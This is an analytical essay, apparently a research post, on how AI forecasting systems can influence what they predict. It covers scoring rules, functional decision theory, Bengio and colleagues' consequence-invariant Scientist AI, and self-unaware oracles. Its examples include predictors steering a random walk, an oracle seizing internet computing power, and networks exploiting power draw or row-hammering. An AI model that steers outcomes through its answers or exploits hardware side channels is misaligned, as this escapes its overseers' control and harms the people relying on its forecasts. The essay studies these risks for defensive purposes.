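If the utility hides its forecast or never makes one, the first group hears 90. The second group still hears the program's answer, p, so the load is 111 − 0.1p. The target is 102.5 if the program answers 85 and 100 if it answers 110. The target again depends on the answer, although the utility's machine has no influence on the app. If the operators who control the water heaters also watch the app, a program that forecasts 85 can again get a perfect score on days when the utility publishes nothing.

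To remove this dependence, the scoring rule would have to be based on what would happen if the program returned 90 on today's data wherever anyone ran it. Households would then hear 90 from both sources, and the load would be 102. The program's real answer could be compared with that target.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a theory of rational choice on suppositions of this form. They compare two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one gives 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other almost certainly will too, because both compute the same function. An agent that follows their theory asks what would happen if its decision function had a different output, rather than what would happen if this one body acted differently. It imagines a corresponding change in everything that depends on that output,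 including other people's predictions of it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Soares likewise suppose that all instances of a function change together.

Changing only one copy can cause a practical problem when something compares the copies. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes an agent with a twin that runs the same source code, and a checker that gives both of them nothing if they act differently. A utility might similarly run its program on two machines and raise an alarm if their answers disagree. If we suppose that one machine returns 90 while the other returns 102, we describe a day with an alarm rather than an ordinary day with a forecast of 90.

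### Which processes count as the computation?

In one thought experiment about changing a result everywhere, an operator watches a perfect simulation of the world for any calculation of the millionth decimal digit of pi. The digit is 1, but every time somebody in the simulation works it out, the operator pauses the simulation and changes the result to 7. Mathematics books in the simulation would give the digit as 7, and anyone there who counted the 7s in the first two million digits would find one too many.

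The instruction is unclear when somebody calculates pi in binary. A number that agrees with pi in every decimal place except the millionth has different binary digits from roughly the 3.3 millionth place onwards. If the operator leaves the binary calculation alone, people who convert the result to decimal will find that it contradicts their books, but changing it affects people who never asked about a decimal digit.

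A rule about the predictor's program would raise similar questions. The app runs an exact copy, so the rule clearly covers it. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a neural network that a trader had trained to imitate the utility's past announcements, or a retired engineer who could guess them from the weather. The forum essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether a different output from the language model Claude Opus 4.6 would imply a different output from Claude Opus 4.7, and sees no way to answer.

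William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no objective answer to whether two physical processes run the same computation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. He adds that, under a loose definition of computation, part of the US economy might happen to match the algorithm and would then have to change along with it.

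Agreed conventions weaken this objection, as they do Putnam's argument. A utility could publish a list of the machines, the program version and the conventions for reading the output. The list would make the supposition definite, but it would not cover a copy that the utility had overlooked, and listing physical quantities on a surface has the same difficulty. MacAskill also points out that people can predict a decision without running anything like the algorithm behind it, for instance from knowing whether the person deciding is Scottish or English. The retired engineer's guesses would influence households, but they would not be an instance of the program on any natural list.

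### Supposing a false result

Suppose everyone accepts the list. The program's text and today's weather data together determine its answer, just as 6288 and 1048 determine their sum. If the answer is 102, there is no possible world in which the same program, running correctly on the same data, returns 90. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from such an impossibility a counterpossible.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, a mathematically impossible task, to illustrate the disagreement between vacuists and non-vacuists. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false. Vacuists hold that every conditional with an impossible if-clause is true, including both of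 these. Non-vacuists hold that some such conditionals are false.

Vacuism would make the cut useless because the scoring rule would have no single target. "If the program had returned 90, the load would have been 102" would be true, and it would still be true with 50 in place of 102.

Huang and Wen defend a form of non-vacuism. Their logic separates worlds that break a metaphysical necessity but still obey classical logic, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, from worlds where logic itself fails and "A" can be true while "A or B" is false. It isn't obvious where a false computation belongs. "This program returns 90" is consistent on its own, but it contradicts the program's text, its data and the rules of arithmetic taken together. Their system also assumes a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition, so somebody would have to choose those worlds before the logic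 could yield a load in megawatts.

Causal models don't offer an easy alternative. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) notes that some variables are defined so that nobody can set them separately from their causes. The average height of a class and total cholesterol are examples. The correct result of a program on given data is more like these variables than like the digits in one machine's memory, which an engineer can overwrite. MacAskill doubts that we can limit the consequences of supposing that a true sum is false. He argues that if one mathematical truth fails, either mathematics as a whole is different, and the laws of nature with it, or a contradiction follows and everything is provable.

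Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage this kind of reasoning in practice. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may be true and therefore impossible to falsify. The example shows that people can reason about an impossibility when they don't know it is one, but a scoring program with the answer of 102 in its memory already has the information that rules out any other answer. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that nobody has a formal way to define the operation it needs, so it assumes a diagram that already shows what depends on the function's output. It describes finding such a diagram from evidence as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

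Changing the result everywhere would not cover run effects either. Every step of the program's calculation leads to 102, so to suppose that it ends in 90, we would have to say which step went differently. The machines' running time, electricity use and heat depend on those steps. If the rule changes only the final digits, the machines still do the same work, and the load still includes the power they use.

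### Replacing the program

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek is more hopeful. He thinks the problem is solvable, though the best solution remains open. He distinguishes two easily confused suppositions: that this function gives another output, which is impossible, and that the agent uses a function that gives another output, which is usually possible because the agent could have used a different function. He argues that the possible supposition is enough for most purposes, but that an artificial agent that knows its own source code may need the impossible one. For those cases he reviews rival theories that include worlds where impossibilities hold, causal models with nodes for mathematical facts, and temporary changes to the meanings of words.

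Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses Newcomb's problem to show how intervening on an agent's procedure differs from intervening on its act. The agent may take either the first box alone or both boxes. The second box contains a small sum x, and an accurate forecaster has put a large sum z in the first only if she predicted that the agent would leave the second. Sjölander's diagram has no arrow from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came earlier. It does have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the theory may affect things the forecaster can observe, such as the agent's eye movements.

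If we intervene on the act, the contents of the first box don't change, so taking both boxes is always worth x more. If we intervene on the decision theory, the prediction can change as well. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when agents follow a theory that takes both boxes instead of one that takes only the first. Sjölander shows that the theory that takes both does better only when Δ is less than x/z. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If Δ is 0.9, agents whose theory takes one box receive $899,000 more on average.

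In the load example, the program that a software company released plays the role of the decision theory, since both the utility's machine and the app depend on it. The scoring rule could be based on the supposition that the company had released a trivial program that always returns 90. This involves no false mathematics, because the company could have released such a program. The utility and the app would both announce 90 without any lengthy calculation, so the load would be 102, with almost no electricity used for computing. Unlike a change to the result alone, this supposition covers the run effects of every copy of the released program.

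It also departs further from the actual world than a single missing run does, because every other customer of the company would have the trivial program too. The date of the imagined release matters as well, because the trader's neural network would imitate the trivial program only if the release came before the announcements on which the trader trained it. And if a rival company had independently written a program that always gives the same forecasts as the company's real program, the imagined release would not change the rival's forecasts, because no arrow leads from the release to them.

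## Does an uncovered effect matter if training never rewards consequences?

A designer who hides the answer, leaves the machine off or imagines a different program has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. Scoring the predictor only against records of past events avoids this, because nothing a computer does today can change last January's meter readings, even through effects nobody has listed.

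The current version of the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is the most explicit design of this kind. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), so the case for the design still rests mainly on argument.

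### The predictor and the released answer

The predictor, Q, is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement y is, given some context x. A layer of ordinary software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, determines what to release to people. The released answer is a separate variable, Q̃(y | x), whose value is either a probability written with B binary digits or the symbol "noprediction", which means the scaffold released nothing. If B is 7, for example, the released probability is a multiple of 1/128.

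Q̃ is an output variable like Y in the load example, and it likewise leaves out the machine.

The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, Dₙ, of n recorded observations. Most human writing enters the dataset as evidence of what somebody claimed. If an engineer wrote that the load would be 90 megawatts, the dataset records that the engineer wrote this, not that the load was 90. The training target is the posterior Pₙ, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a broad prior, P₀, on Dₙ. The training objective, J, measures the distance between Q and Pₙ and is zero only when they agree on every question.

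Because the predictor treats released answers as interventions, training may work through an imagined chain of events that includes a released answer, but no learning signal may then flow back through that answer into Q. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that the difference between intervening and conditioning matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. Only then could it take its own announcement of 90 as evidence of a mild day.

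In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about a simulated world in which the AI did not exist or did not affect anything. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer already knows that its premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. The 2026 design changes the question to what will happen once people have the answer.

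Such questions are hard to learn from records because people receive only one answer on any one occasion. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes evaluating these hypothetical cases accurately as an open problem. One suggestion in the 2026 design is to create small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its target, and add the results to the dataset.

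### A ban on rewarding consequences

The design's central rule is that training must not favour or penalise a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or merely desired. The rule covers the objective, the procedure for updating the network and the method of choosing among saved versions.

The rule forbids ordinary reinforcement learning on the effects of answers. It also forbids a developer from releasing several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. It allows the predictor to learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and it allows the scaffold to withhold a dangerous answer.

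Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, called consequence-invariance. Consider a shuffle, σ, which rearranges the possible worlds reversibly, leaves the past unchanged and preserves every prior probability. One example swaps heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every pair of questions that it can answer. An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so that it gives a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score. A training process has the property if it treats the two in the same way at each update.

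The ideal posterior passes this test. Pₙ(y | x) is a ratio of two prior probabilities, the probability of x, y and the dataset together divided by the probability of x and the dataset. A shuffle preserves both probabilities and leaves the dataset unchanged. A predictor that answers "one half" to every question also passes, so passing does not show accuracy. A real network will almost certainly fail at the start of training because its errors are lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the objective and the training process, not to each network during training.

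### A random walk that the predictor could steer

An example shows what the symmetry rules out. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true one. A predictor could therefore steer the marker while making perfectly accurate forecasts.

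The shuffle here is a mirror that swaps left and right throughout the future. A consequence-invariant predictor's announcements at positions z and −z must add up to 1.

| Position | Announcement that steers towards 5 | Announcement that steers towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The announcements in the second column break the rule, because those at −3 and 3 add up to 1.5. No consequence-invariant predictor can drive the marker to 5 from both sides. Such a predictor could draw the marker towards 5 from the positive side only if it drew it equally strongly towards −5 from the negative side, and where the marker ended up would then depend on chance.

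The last column obeys the rule, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against steering towards 0. The effect can be large. If the predictor announces 3/4 at every negative position and 1/4 at every positive one, the marker spends about 93 percent of its time within two steps of 0. If the marker were instead unsteered and equally likely to step either way, its position after 10,000 steps would have a standard deviation of 100.

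They also state that the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles carry an outcome to a different one that the predictor's bounded language can also express, but they do not analyse this. The example also assumes that every possible announcement is equally likely under the prior before deployment.

These limits matter for run effects. The shuffles apply to every future variable, so in principle they include statements about heat and electricity as well as people's reactions. But a shuffle has to preserve the causal laws, so it can't swap a world where computers add to the load on a grid for one where the same computers reduce it. Consequence-invariance imposes no constraint where the past already determines an outcome. The fixed dataset therefore has to provide most of the protection against an incentive to use a machine's electricity.

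### Why fixed records remove the incentive

A fixed dataset meets the demand for a cut that covers every effect. The data were recorded before the run, so nothing the run does can change the records that score it. The designer does not need to know whether an effect would travel through a forecast, a power cable or a memory delay. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* applies the same principle to hidden answers, but in that design a run's electricity use could still change the score.

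The two load predictors made identical forecasts but had expected squared errors of 16 and 25 against the live meter, because one's power use happened to smooth the load. On a shared set of old records, their errors must be equal.

The reply also applies to effects that designers might not think of as outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a model might try to influence how often people ask it for predictions. If the developer fixes the training questions in advance, a predictor gains nothing in training by making people want to consult it.

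Fixed records remove only the reward for steering, so a data centre that trains on them can still disturb the grid.

### How consequences could affect training again

A "fixed dataset" is an ideal that engineers have to maintain on physical machines. Suppose a candidate network's calculations draw so much power that a circuit breaker trips, and the engineers restart training from a version they saved an hour earlier. They have discarded the later version because of a run effect, although no entry in the dataset changed. Similarly, if training stops after a set number of hours, a network that runs faster may go through more updates. A hardware fault could also corrupt the dataset on disk, although comparing it with a protected copy would probably reveal the damage.

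None of these examples would plausibly teach a predictor to manipulate a town's electricity demand. But the reply assumes that training on the physical machine literally fits Bengio and colleagues' description of consequence-invariant training, in which the objective and updates depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior. If it does, no later effect can influence training by any route, but it doesn't when a tripped breaker affects the training run.

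The ban's wording leaves another gap because it refers to the consequences of deploying a predictor's answers. Suppose a grid operator pays the data centre to use power at convenient times, and the developer keeps whichever version of the predictor earns the most. The developer is then selecting predictors for a consequence of running them, even if nobody reads their answers. The narrow wording does not clearly forbid this, although the broader description of training would.

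The ban could instead cover the consequences of running a predictor. This would close the gap, but it would also forbid the common practice of preferring a network because it uses less electricity. Bengio and colleagues could exempt total energy use, which is easy to measure and audit, while still forbidding rewards based on when or where the energy is used.

Later datasets create a slower kind of feedback, because the design allows observations made after deployment to be added to the data for a later training run. If every run of the predictor last winter was long, the new records will show a load of 105 megawatts on cold days when the utility announced 100. The next predictor can learn this as an ordinary fact, even though its predecessor was never rewarded for the extra 5 megawatts.

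The danger comes from how a developer compares versions. Suppose two towns each use a different one of the two predictors that make identical forecasts. If the developer scores each version on its own town's records, the errors are 25 and 16, and the developer keeps the version whose power use smoothed the load. If it scores both versions on the combined records, with equal numbers from each town, both have an error of 20.5. The records are fixed in both cases, but only the second comparison ignores each predictor's effect on the world.

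A similar mistake could happen over time. If one version's electricity use made last winter's load unusually regular, that winter would be easier for every predictor to forecast. A developer who compared each year's error with the previous year's might credit that version for the improvement and design the next one to resemble it. Bengio and colleagues rule this out too, since they say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. Enforcing this would require rules for the developers as well as for the training program.

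### Could training produce a steering predictor by accident?

Even without a reward for consequences, training might produce a predictor that pursues them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a predictor may regain an incentive to manipulate the world if it is non-myopic, meaning that it gives up accuracy on one answer for the sake of later ones. Fornasiere and colleagues want the training signal to depend only on the accuracy of the current answer. A network trained this way could still acquire a longer-term aim that training never rewarded.

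Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument about rarity. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the scaffold's safety check would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If we sort randomly initialised networks into bands with similar values of J, R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

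They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm usually needs many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor monitoring it must miss the danger 100 times per user. If one predictor in 100 made each of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure only conveys the scale. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors.

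Nobody can calculate either number directly for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar values of J, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover run effects because it is only about a predictor's answers. A predictor in this framework is a function that assigns a probability to each question and keeps no memory between questions, so two programs that always give the same answers are the same predictor, even if one draws 1 megawatt and the other draws 5. Even a program that computed Pₙ perfectly would give off heat, and harm from the extra power would not require a single mistaken answer, let alone thousands of coordinated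 ones.

The argument might extend to more elaborate run effects. A network that timed its calculations to send messages to a program on a neighbouring chip would need an unusual pattern of behaviour, and training on fixed records would not reward that pattern. It seems reasonable to expect such networks to be rare for the same reasons. Proving this would require counting programs and the ways of running them, because a count of functions cannot distinguish between programs, or ways of running them, that compute the same function. Even that argument would not cover ordinary heat and electricity use, because they are not rare.

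### Comparing release with abstention

Whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on a comparison between two policies. Under one, the scaffold releases answers that pass its safety check. Under the other, it returns "noprediction" to every question. If H is the chosen harm and γ is the first policy, the measure is

logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ = γ)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ = noprediction)),

with negative results counted as zero. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

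Both interventions set the released answer. The framework has no variable for the run, so the formula does not specify what the machine is doing while the scaffold abstains. Suppose the risk of harm over a whole deployment is as follows.

| What happens | Probability of harm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No run | 1% | −4.595 |
| The machine runs, but the scaffold releases nothing | 2% | −3.892 |
| The machine runs and the scaffold releases answers | 3% | −3.476 |

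If an abstaining machine still computes, the measure compares the last two rows and gives 0.42, because the effect of the run is in both rows and cancels out. Comparing release with no run gives 1.12. The odds of harm under release are about 1.5 times the odds under silent running, but about 3.1 times the odds with the machine off. With a safety threshold of 1, the deployment passes the first comparison and fails the second.

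The details of the safety check favour the first reading. Before deciding whether to withhold an answer, the scaffold has to query the predictor at least three times, to get its estimate, its forecast of harm if people receive that estimate, and its forecast of harm if they receive nothing. A refusal can therefore use as much computing as an answer. If the scaffold then withholds the answer, the risk in this example falls from 3 percent to 2 percent, not to 1 percent.

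Abstention can also arguably be read as not running the machine at all. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and that inaction follows from it. A company that decided in advance to refuse every question would have no reason to compute any answers. On this reading, the baseline risk is 1 percent, and the measure does include the effects of the run.

Intermediate cases are also possible. A utility that received only refusals might switch the machine off halfway through the winter. If this made the risk under constant abstention 1.5 percent, the measure would be 0.71. Part of the effect of running the machine would count and part would cancel, because the intervention on the answers would change how often the machine ran.

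In the load example, the choice can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose that each forecast takes a long run, which adds 5 megawatts to the load, and that households hear the default of 90 whenever the scaffold abstains. On a cold day, the load is 105 megawatts if the utility releases a forecast of 100, 107 if the machine runs but the scaffold withholds the forecast, and 102 if the machine is off. Releasing the forecast therefore lowers the load by 2 megawatts compared with withholding it, but raises the load by 3 compared with leaving the machine off.

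The predictor's estimate of the load after "noprediction" may depend on which days its records contain. Records from before the utility installed the machine would suggest 102, while records from days when the machine computed a forecast and the scaffold withheld it would suggest 107. A dataset that mixes both kinds of day without recording whether the machine was running might lead to an estimate somewhere in between, because "noprediction" is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol.

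Heitzig's proposal also needs a baseline. The predictor would report a set of values fixed by a mathematical rule, so it could not choose among self-fulfilling answers. Every set the rule allows contains the outcome that follows a refusal to answer, which Heitzig treats as a baseline with no information. For the utility, that outcome could again be 102 or 107.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is part of the world. They expect their framework to need a better way of handling constraints and abstraction, but leave this outside the scope of their paper. It could help determine when a single variable for the run adequately represents everything the machine does.

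A simpler repair to the harm measure may be available sooner. The predictor's language can already describe physical conditions, such as "the forecasting computers are switched off all winter". The designers could add this condition to the baseline, so that the measure compared releasing the prediction with not running the predictor at all. They would still have to decide before each run whether to start it, and the predictor could not make that decision for them without running.

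## Does it help if the predictor has no model of its own hardware?

A predictor that can describe the computers it runs on has some of the information it would need to exploit their effects on the world. Some researchers have therefore proposed keeping that information out of its model of the world. If the model never represents the predictor as a physical cause, the predictor can't plan to use the electricity, heat or timing of its own calculations, though these effects still happen.

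### An oracle that is certain it affects nothing

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018), a forum post that its pseudonymous author thought was probably wrong somehow, describes an oracle that believes it is an epiphenomenon, something that has causes but no effects. The "box" is whatever confines the oracle, and a hole is any way out. The oracle is certain that its actions can't affect the world it observes or its own internal state, but it can still reason about how other things affect one another. It writes correct answers because that is its final goal, not because it expects anyone to read them.

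The idea puts to use a known defect of AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats the world as separate from itself. AIXI cannot represent that an outside event could change its own calculations, and Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that it would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. *Anvil Problem* explains that AIXI's definition assumes it will keep choosing the best action until some final date, even if something has predictably destroyed the machine. This would be a serious fault in a robot, but SilentCal argues that an oracle has few ways to damage itself and no strong reason to look for them.

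*Anvil Problem* mentions that a careful change to AIXI's definition may remove the defect. In one such version, the agent works out which actions it would have chosen and compares them with what it sees itself do. If engineers gently tamper with its circuits, it should learn that physical events can corrupt its actions, and so avoid the anvil, without ever representing itself as a computer. This is useful for a robot, but it also suggests that experience can substitute for self-knowledge. The designer of an epiphenomenal oracle would have to prevent the oracle from learning in this way.

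SilentCal gives an example of how the false belief might help. Suppose the oracle needs a calculation that its own hardware would take too long to do. By accident, it makes computers across the internet do the calculation and send back the result. Most systems could infer that their own activity had produced the result, and then repeat that activity. This oracle has to find another explanation, and SilentCal expects it to conclude that a physical AI exactly like it exists somewhere in the world.

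The utility's predictor could be in the same position. It could learn from records that the computers in a certain building draw 5 megawatts during a long run. It would lack only the fact that those computers are running its own calculation. The proposal therefore allows a detailed model of the hardware, as long as the predictor never identifies that hardware as its own.

A counterfactual oracle earns a score only when its answer stays hidden. When asked how the epiphenomenal oracle differed from this, SilentCal replied that hiding the answer doesn't constrain how the oracle reaches it. A counterfactual oracle could still raise its score by taking over other computers to improve its hidden forecast. The epiphenomenal oracle's false belief applies to every step of its reasoning as well as to its answer.

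### The physical twin

The oracle's explanation for the stolen computing power creates a new risk, because the oracle may start to reason about what its supposed twin will do. Suppose extra computing power is worth 10 points to the oracle, and an attempt to seize it wastes processing time worth 1 point. In the oracle's model, only the twin's attempt can succeed.

| | Twin tries | Twin does not try |
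|---|---|---|
| Oracle tries | 9 | −1 |
| Oracle does not try | 10 | 0 |

The oracle expects to do 1 point better by not trying, whatever the twin does. If it considers only what its own action would cause, it leaves the hole alone and expects the twin to do the same. But an oracle that followed functional decision theory would suppose that both choices change together, so it would compare 9 with 0 and try. The "twin" is really the oracle's own machine, so the attempt might work. SilentCal assumes the first kind of reasoning and calls this the part of the proposal that probably needs more work.

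The twin also makes the answers less safe. In the oracle's model, nobody acts on the oracle's own forecast, but households do act on the twin's. The oracle predicts that the twin will forecast as well as it does, so both search for a number that comes true once the twin announces it. Leaving aside the computers' electricity, that number in the load example is 100, or possibly 85 if the utility would switch off water heaters in response. SilentCal accepts this and recommends adding a separate method for making answers safe.

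The proposal would fail for a system that learns by trial and error. Such a system can try random actions and repeat the ones that get results without believing that its actions have effects. SilentCal thinks the idea could work only for a system that reasons explicitly from probabilities, as AIXI does. Even then, the oracle might write a helper program that learned by trial and error, and the helper would not share the oracle's false belief.

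### A world model with no "me"

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes a system with no beliefs about itself. It learns by predicting hidden parts of a large body of data, such as internet text and video, and nothing in its world model is labeled "me" or "my actions". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it is the project.

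People would ask the system questions about the world. To find a cancer treatment, they might ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years, and then test the treatment themselves. If this works and the newspapers report it, the system might answer a later question about Alzheimer's disease by saying that the scientists in Mexico will get a cure from their oracle. Byrnes suggests asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. This resembles the world without oracles that Rubi and Johannes discuss, and it has the same problem that it is hard to say what counts as an oracle.

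Physical details could still leak into the world model. Byrnes's example is a race condition, a programming fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The order can depend on the processor's temperature or on what else the computer is doing, so the result carries information about the machine. He suggests labelling every variable as information about either the world or the system, and using automatic checks to keep the two separate.

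A commenter proposed removing the system's influence from its data instead, but doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly. Byrnes agreed that it would be very hard. He answered that a system needs both a record of its operations and a record of what followed to learn what those operations do, and he would remove only the first. For the utility, this means giving the predictor the meter readings but no log of how long its runs took. If complicated weather lengthens the runs, the predictor might learn that such weather adds 4 megawatts to the load, which would make its forecasts accurate without identifying the cause.

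Byrnes later marked two of his examples as mistaken. He had written that any program which takes an input, performs a deterministic calculation and gives an output is self-unaware, but this doesn't follow from his definition. He had also described an unlimited computer that searches for the simplest program able to predict everything on the internet. The search may have no concept of itself, but he realised that the program it finds might have one. Within weeks he had replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). He later added a note to it saying that he was no longer excited about the direction.

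### Whether training would produce such a system

The second correction followed an exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of an agent, but said that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one. He pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it.

In the load example, suppose households always hear 90, and half of the runs on cold days are long for reasons that aren't in the weather data. As before, the load is 103 megawatts after a short run and 107 after a long one. A predictor that can't connect its own run with the load does best by always forecasting 105, for a squared error of 4. A predictor that can detect when its current run is long, and has a model of how run length affects the load, can forecast 103 or 107 correctly each time. Training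 against the live meter would favour the second predictor.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, argues that ignorance is the more natural outcome. The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary prediction machine whose world model may include the machine itself but gives it no special status. Maxwell compares it to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but still has to learn how brains work by observation, like anyone else.

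Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that the network will need a model of the predictor if the training data contain enough information about it. The network would then store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its model of a machine that makes predictions. Training tends to favour simpler networks, so he expected the same machinery to serve both purposes, which would connect the predictor with the model of it. Maxwell replied that using the same knowledge for two things doesn't require treating them as one thing. Someone who knows how staplers work can apply that knowledge to every stapler in an office without concluding that they are all one stapler.

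Neither tested the claim on a real network. Lukas Finnveden, who also commented, thought the answer depended on whether predictions affect the data used to score them. If they do, training should favour a model that takes its own influence into account. If the developer trains only on data that the predictor can't affect and then stops training, he agreed that training probably wouldn't favour such a model. The figures above fit his view, because the advantage of self-knowledge came entirely from scoring against a meter that the predictor's computers could disturb.

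### Useful effects without a plan

A commenter on Byrnes's 2019 post raised a different objection, pointing out that evolution has no knowledge of itself, yet it has produced organisms that preserve themselves, gather resources and become more efficient. A process can therefore achieve goal-like results without any model of what it is doing.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing three cases. A rock produces useful results only by chance. Useful changes in bacteria also begin by chance, but mutations that help the bacteria survive become more common. A person can foresee a useful result and aim for it from the start. He accepted that any program might improve the way bacteria do, through its physical effects, but thought the greatest danger came from foresight. To plan a takeover of the power grid, a system has to represent how its own operations would lead to that takeover.

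The commenter answered with an imaginary program that tries to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that lets it overwrite other programs' memory. It then finds that certain network messages bring back more zeros, and eventually floods the internet with traffic. The commenter conceded that this would take a lot of luck. As a more modest example, the commenter recalled a real program that won a contest by taking up so much of a computer's memory that its rivals couldn't run.

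Thompson's evolved circuit is better evidence because he documented it in detail. The circuit had no self-knowledge to remove, but it still evolved to use interactions missing from its wiring diagram. It used them only to do its assigned task.

In *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* (2021), Byrnes writes that "self-awareness" was the wrong term. He instead distinguishes a program's effects inside its intended calculation from its effects through the outside world. The effects inside the calculation would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. He calls processing "4th-wall-breaking" if an operation becomes more or less likely because of its anticipated effects through the outside world. The anticipation doesn't have to be an explicit prediction. A robot that moves at random, receives a reward and then repeats the movement meets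 the definition.

By contrast, a network could learn to predict its own internal activity, a kind of self-knowledge, and still stay within its intended calculation without using any operation for its outside effects. Self-knowledge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for using run effects.

The 2021 post also explains why the method of training matters. Suppose households hear 90 on a cold day, the predictor forecasts 105, and one of its settings, d, adds d megawatts to its computers' power draw without changing the forecast. The squared error is

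(105 − 102 − d)² = (3 − d)².

When d is 1, the error is 4. Training by trial and error might change d to 2 and keep the change because the error falls to 1. Training by numerical differentiation, which changes each setting slightly and measures the result, would also increase d, because the error is about 3.96 at d = 1.01.

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, instead uses calculus to trace how each setting affects the score through the steps of the program. It treats the metered load of 103 as a fixed number, and the forecast doesn't depend on d, so the calculated effect of d is zero. Backpropagation therefore moves the forecast towards 103 and doesn't change d.

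Byrnes applies this argument to row-hammering, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. If a network accidentally improved its score this way, trial and error would preserve and refine the trick, while backpropagation would be as likely to lose it as to keep it. He regards training by backpropagation as partial protection. Developers also choose among finished networks by comparing their results, and this form of trial and error could again select for physical effects.

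Byrnes doesn't think the barrier is perfect. Some people suspect that they live in a computer simulation, and a few may try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right, ordinary reasoning inside the simulation would have led to attempts to affect the world outside. Byrnes hopes that a network trained only to predict would be less likely to make such attempts, because nothing in its training would reward it for considering the outside effects of its calculations. A commenter objected that training could still produce a network with outside aims if that network happened to be simple. Byrnes thought that a network unable to plan in the real world would be simpler still, but said he was not very certain.

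### Consequence-blind and counterfactual oracles

The word "oracle" covers systems that avoid influencing the world for different reasons. In 2023, Rubi and Johannes distinguished counterfactual oracles, which make predictions about a world in which they have no influence, from consequence-blind oracles, which ignore any relation between their predictions and their model of the world. An oracle can be either one without being the other, as the water-heater version of the load example shows.

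| World it predicts | Aware of consequences | Blind to consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The actual day | Can choose 85, because the utility will make it come true | Treats the utility's predictor as somebody else's machine, but may still arrive at 85 or 100 |
| A day on which nobody reads the answer | Can work out 102, but may shade its answer for the effect on real households | Forecasts 102 without considering what people will do with it |

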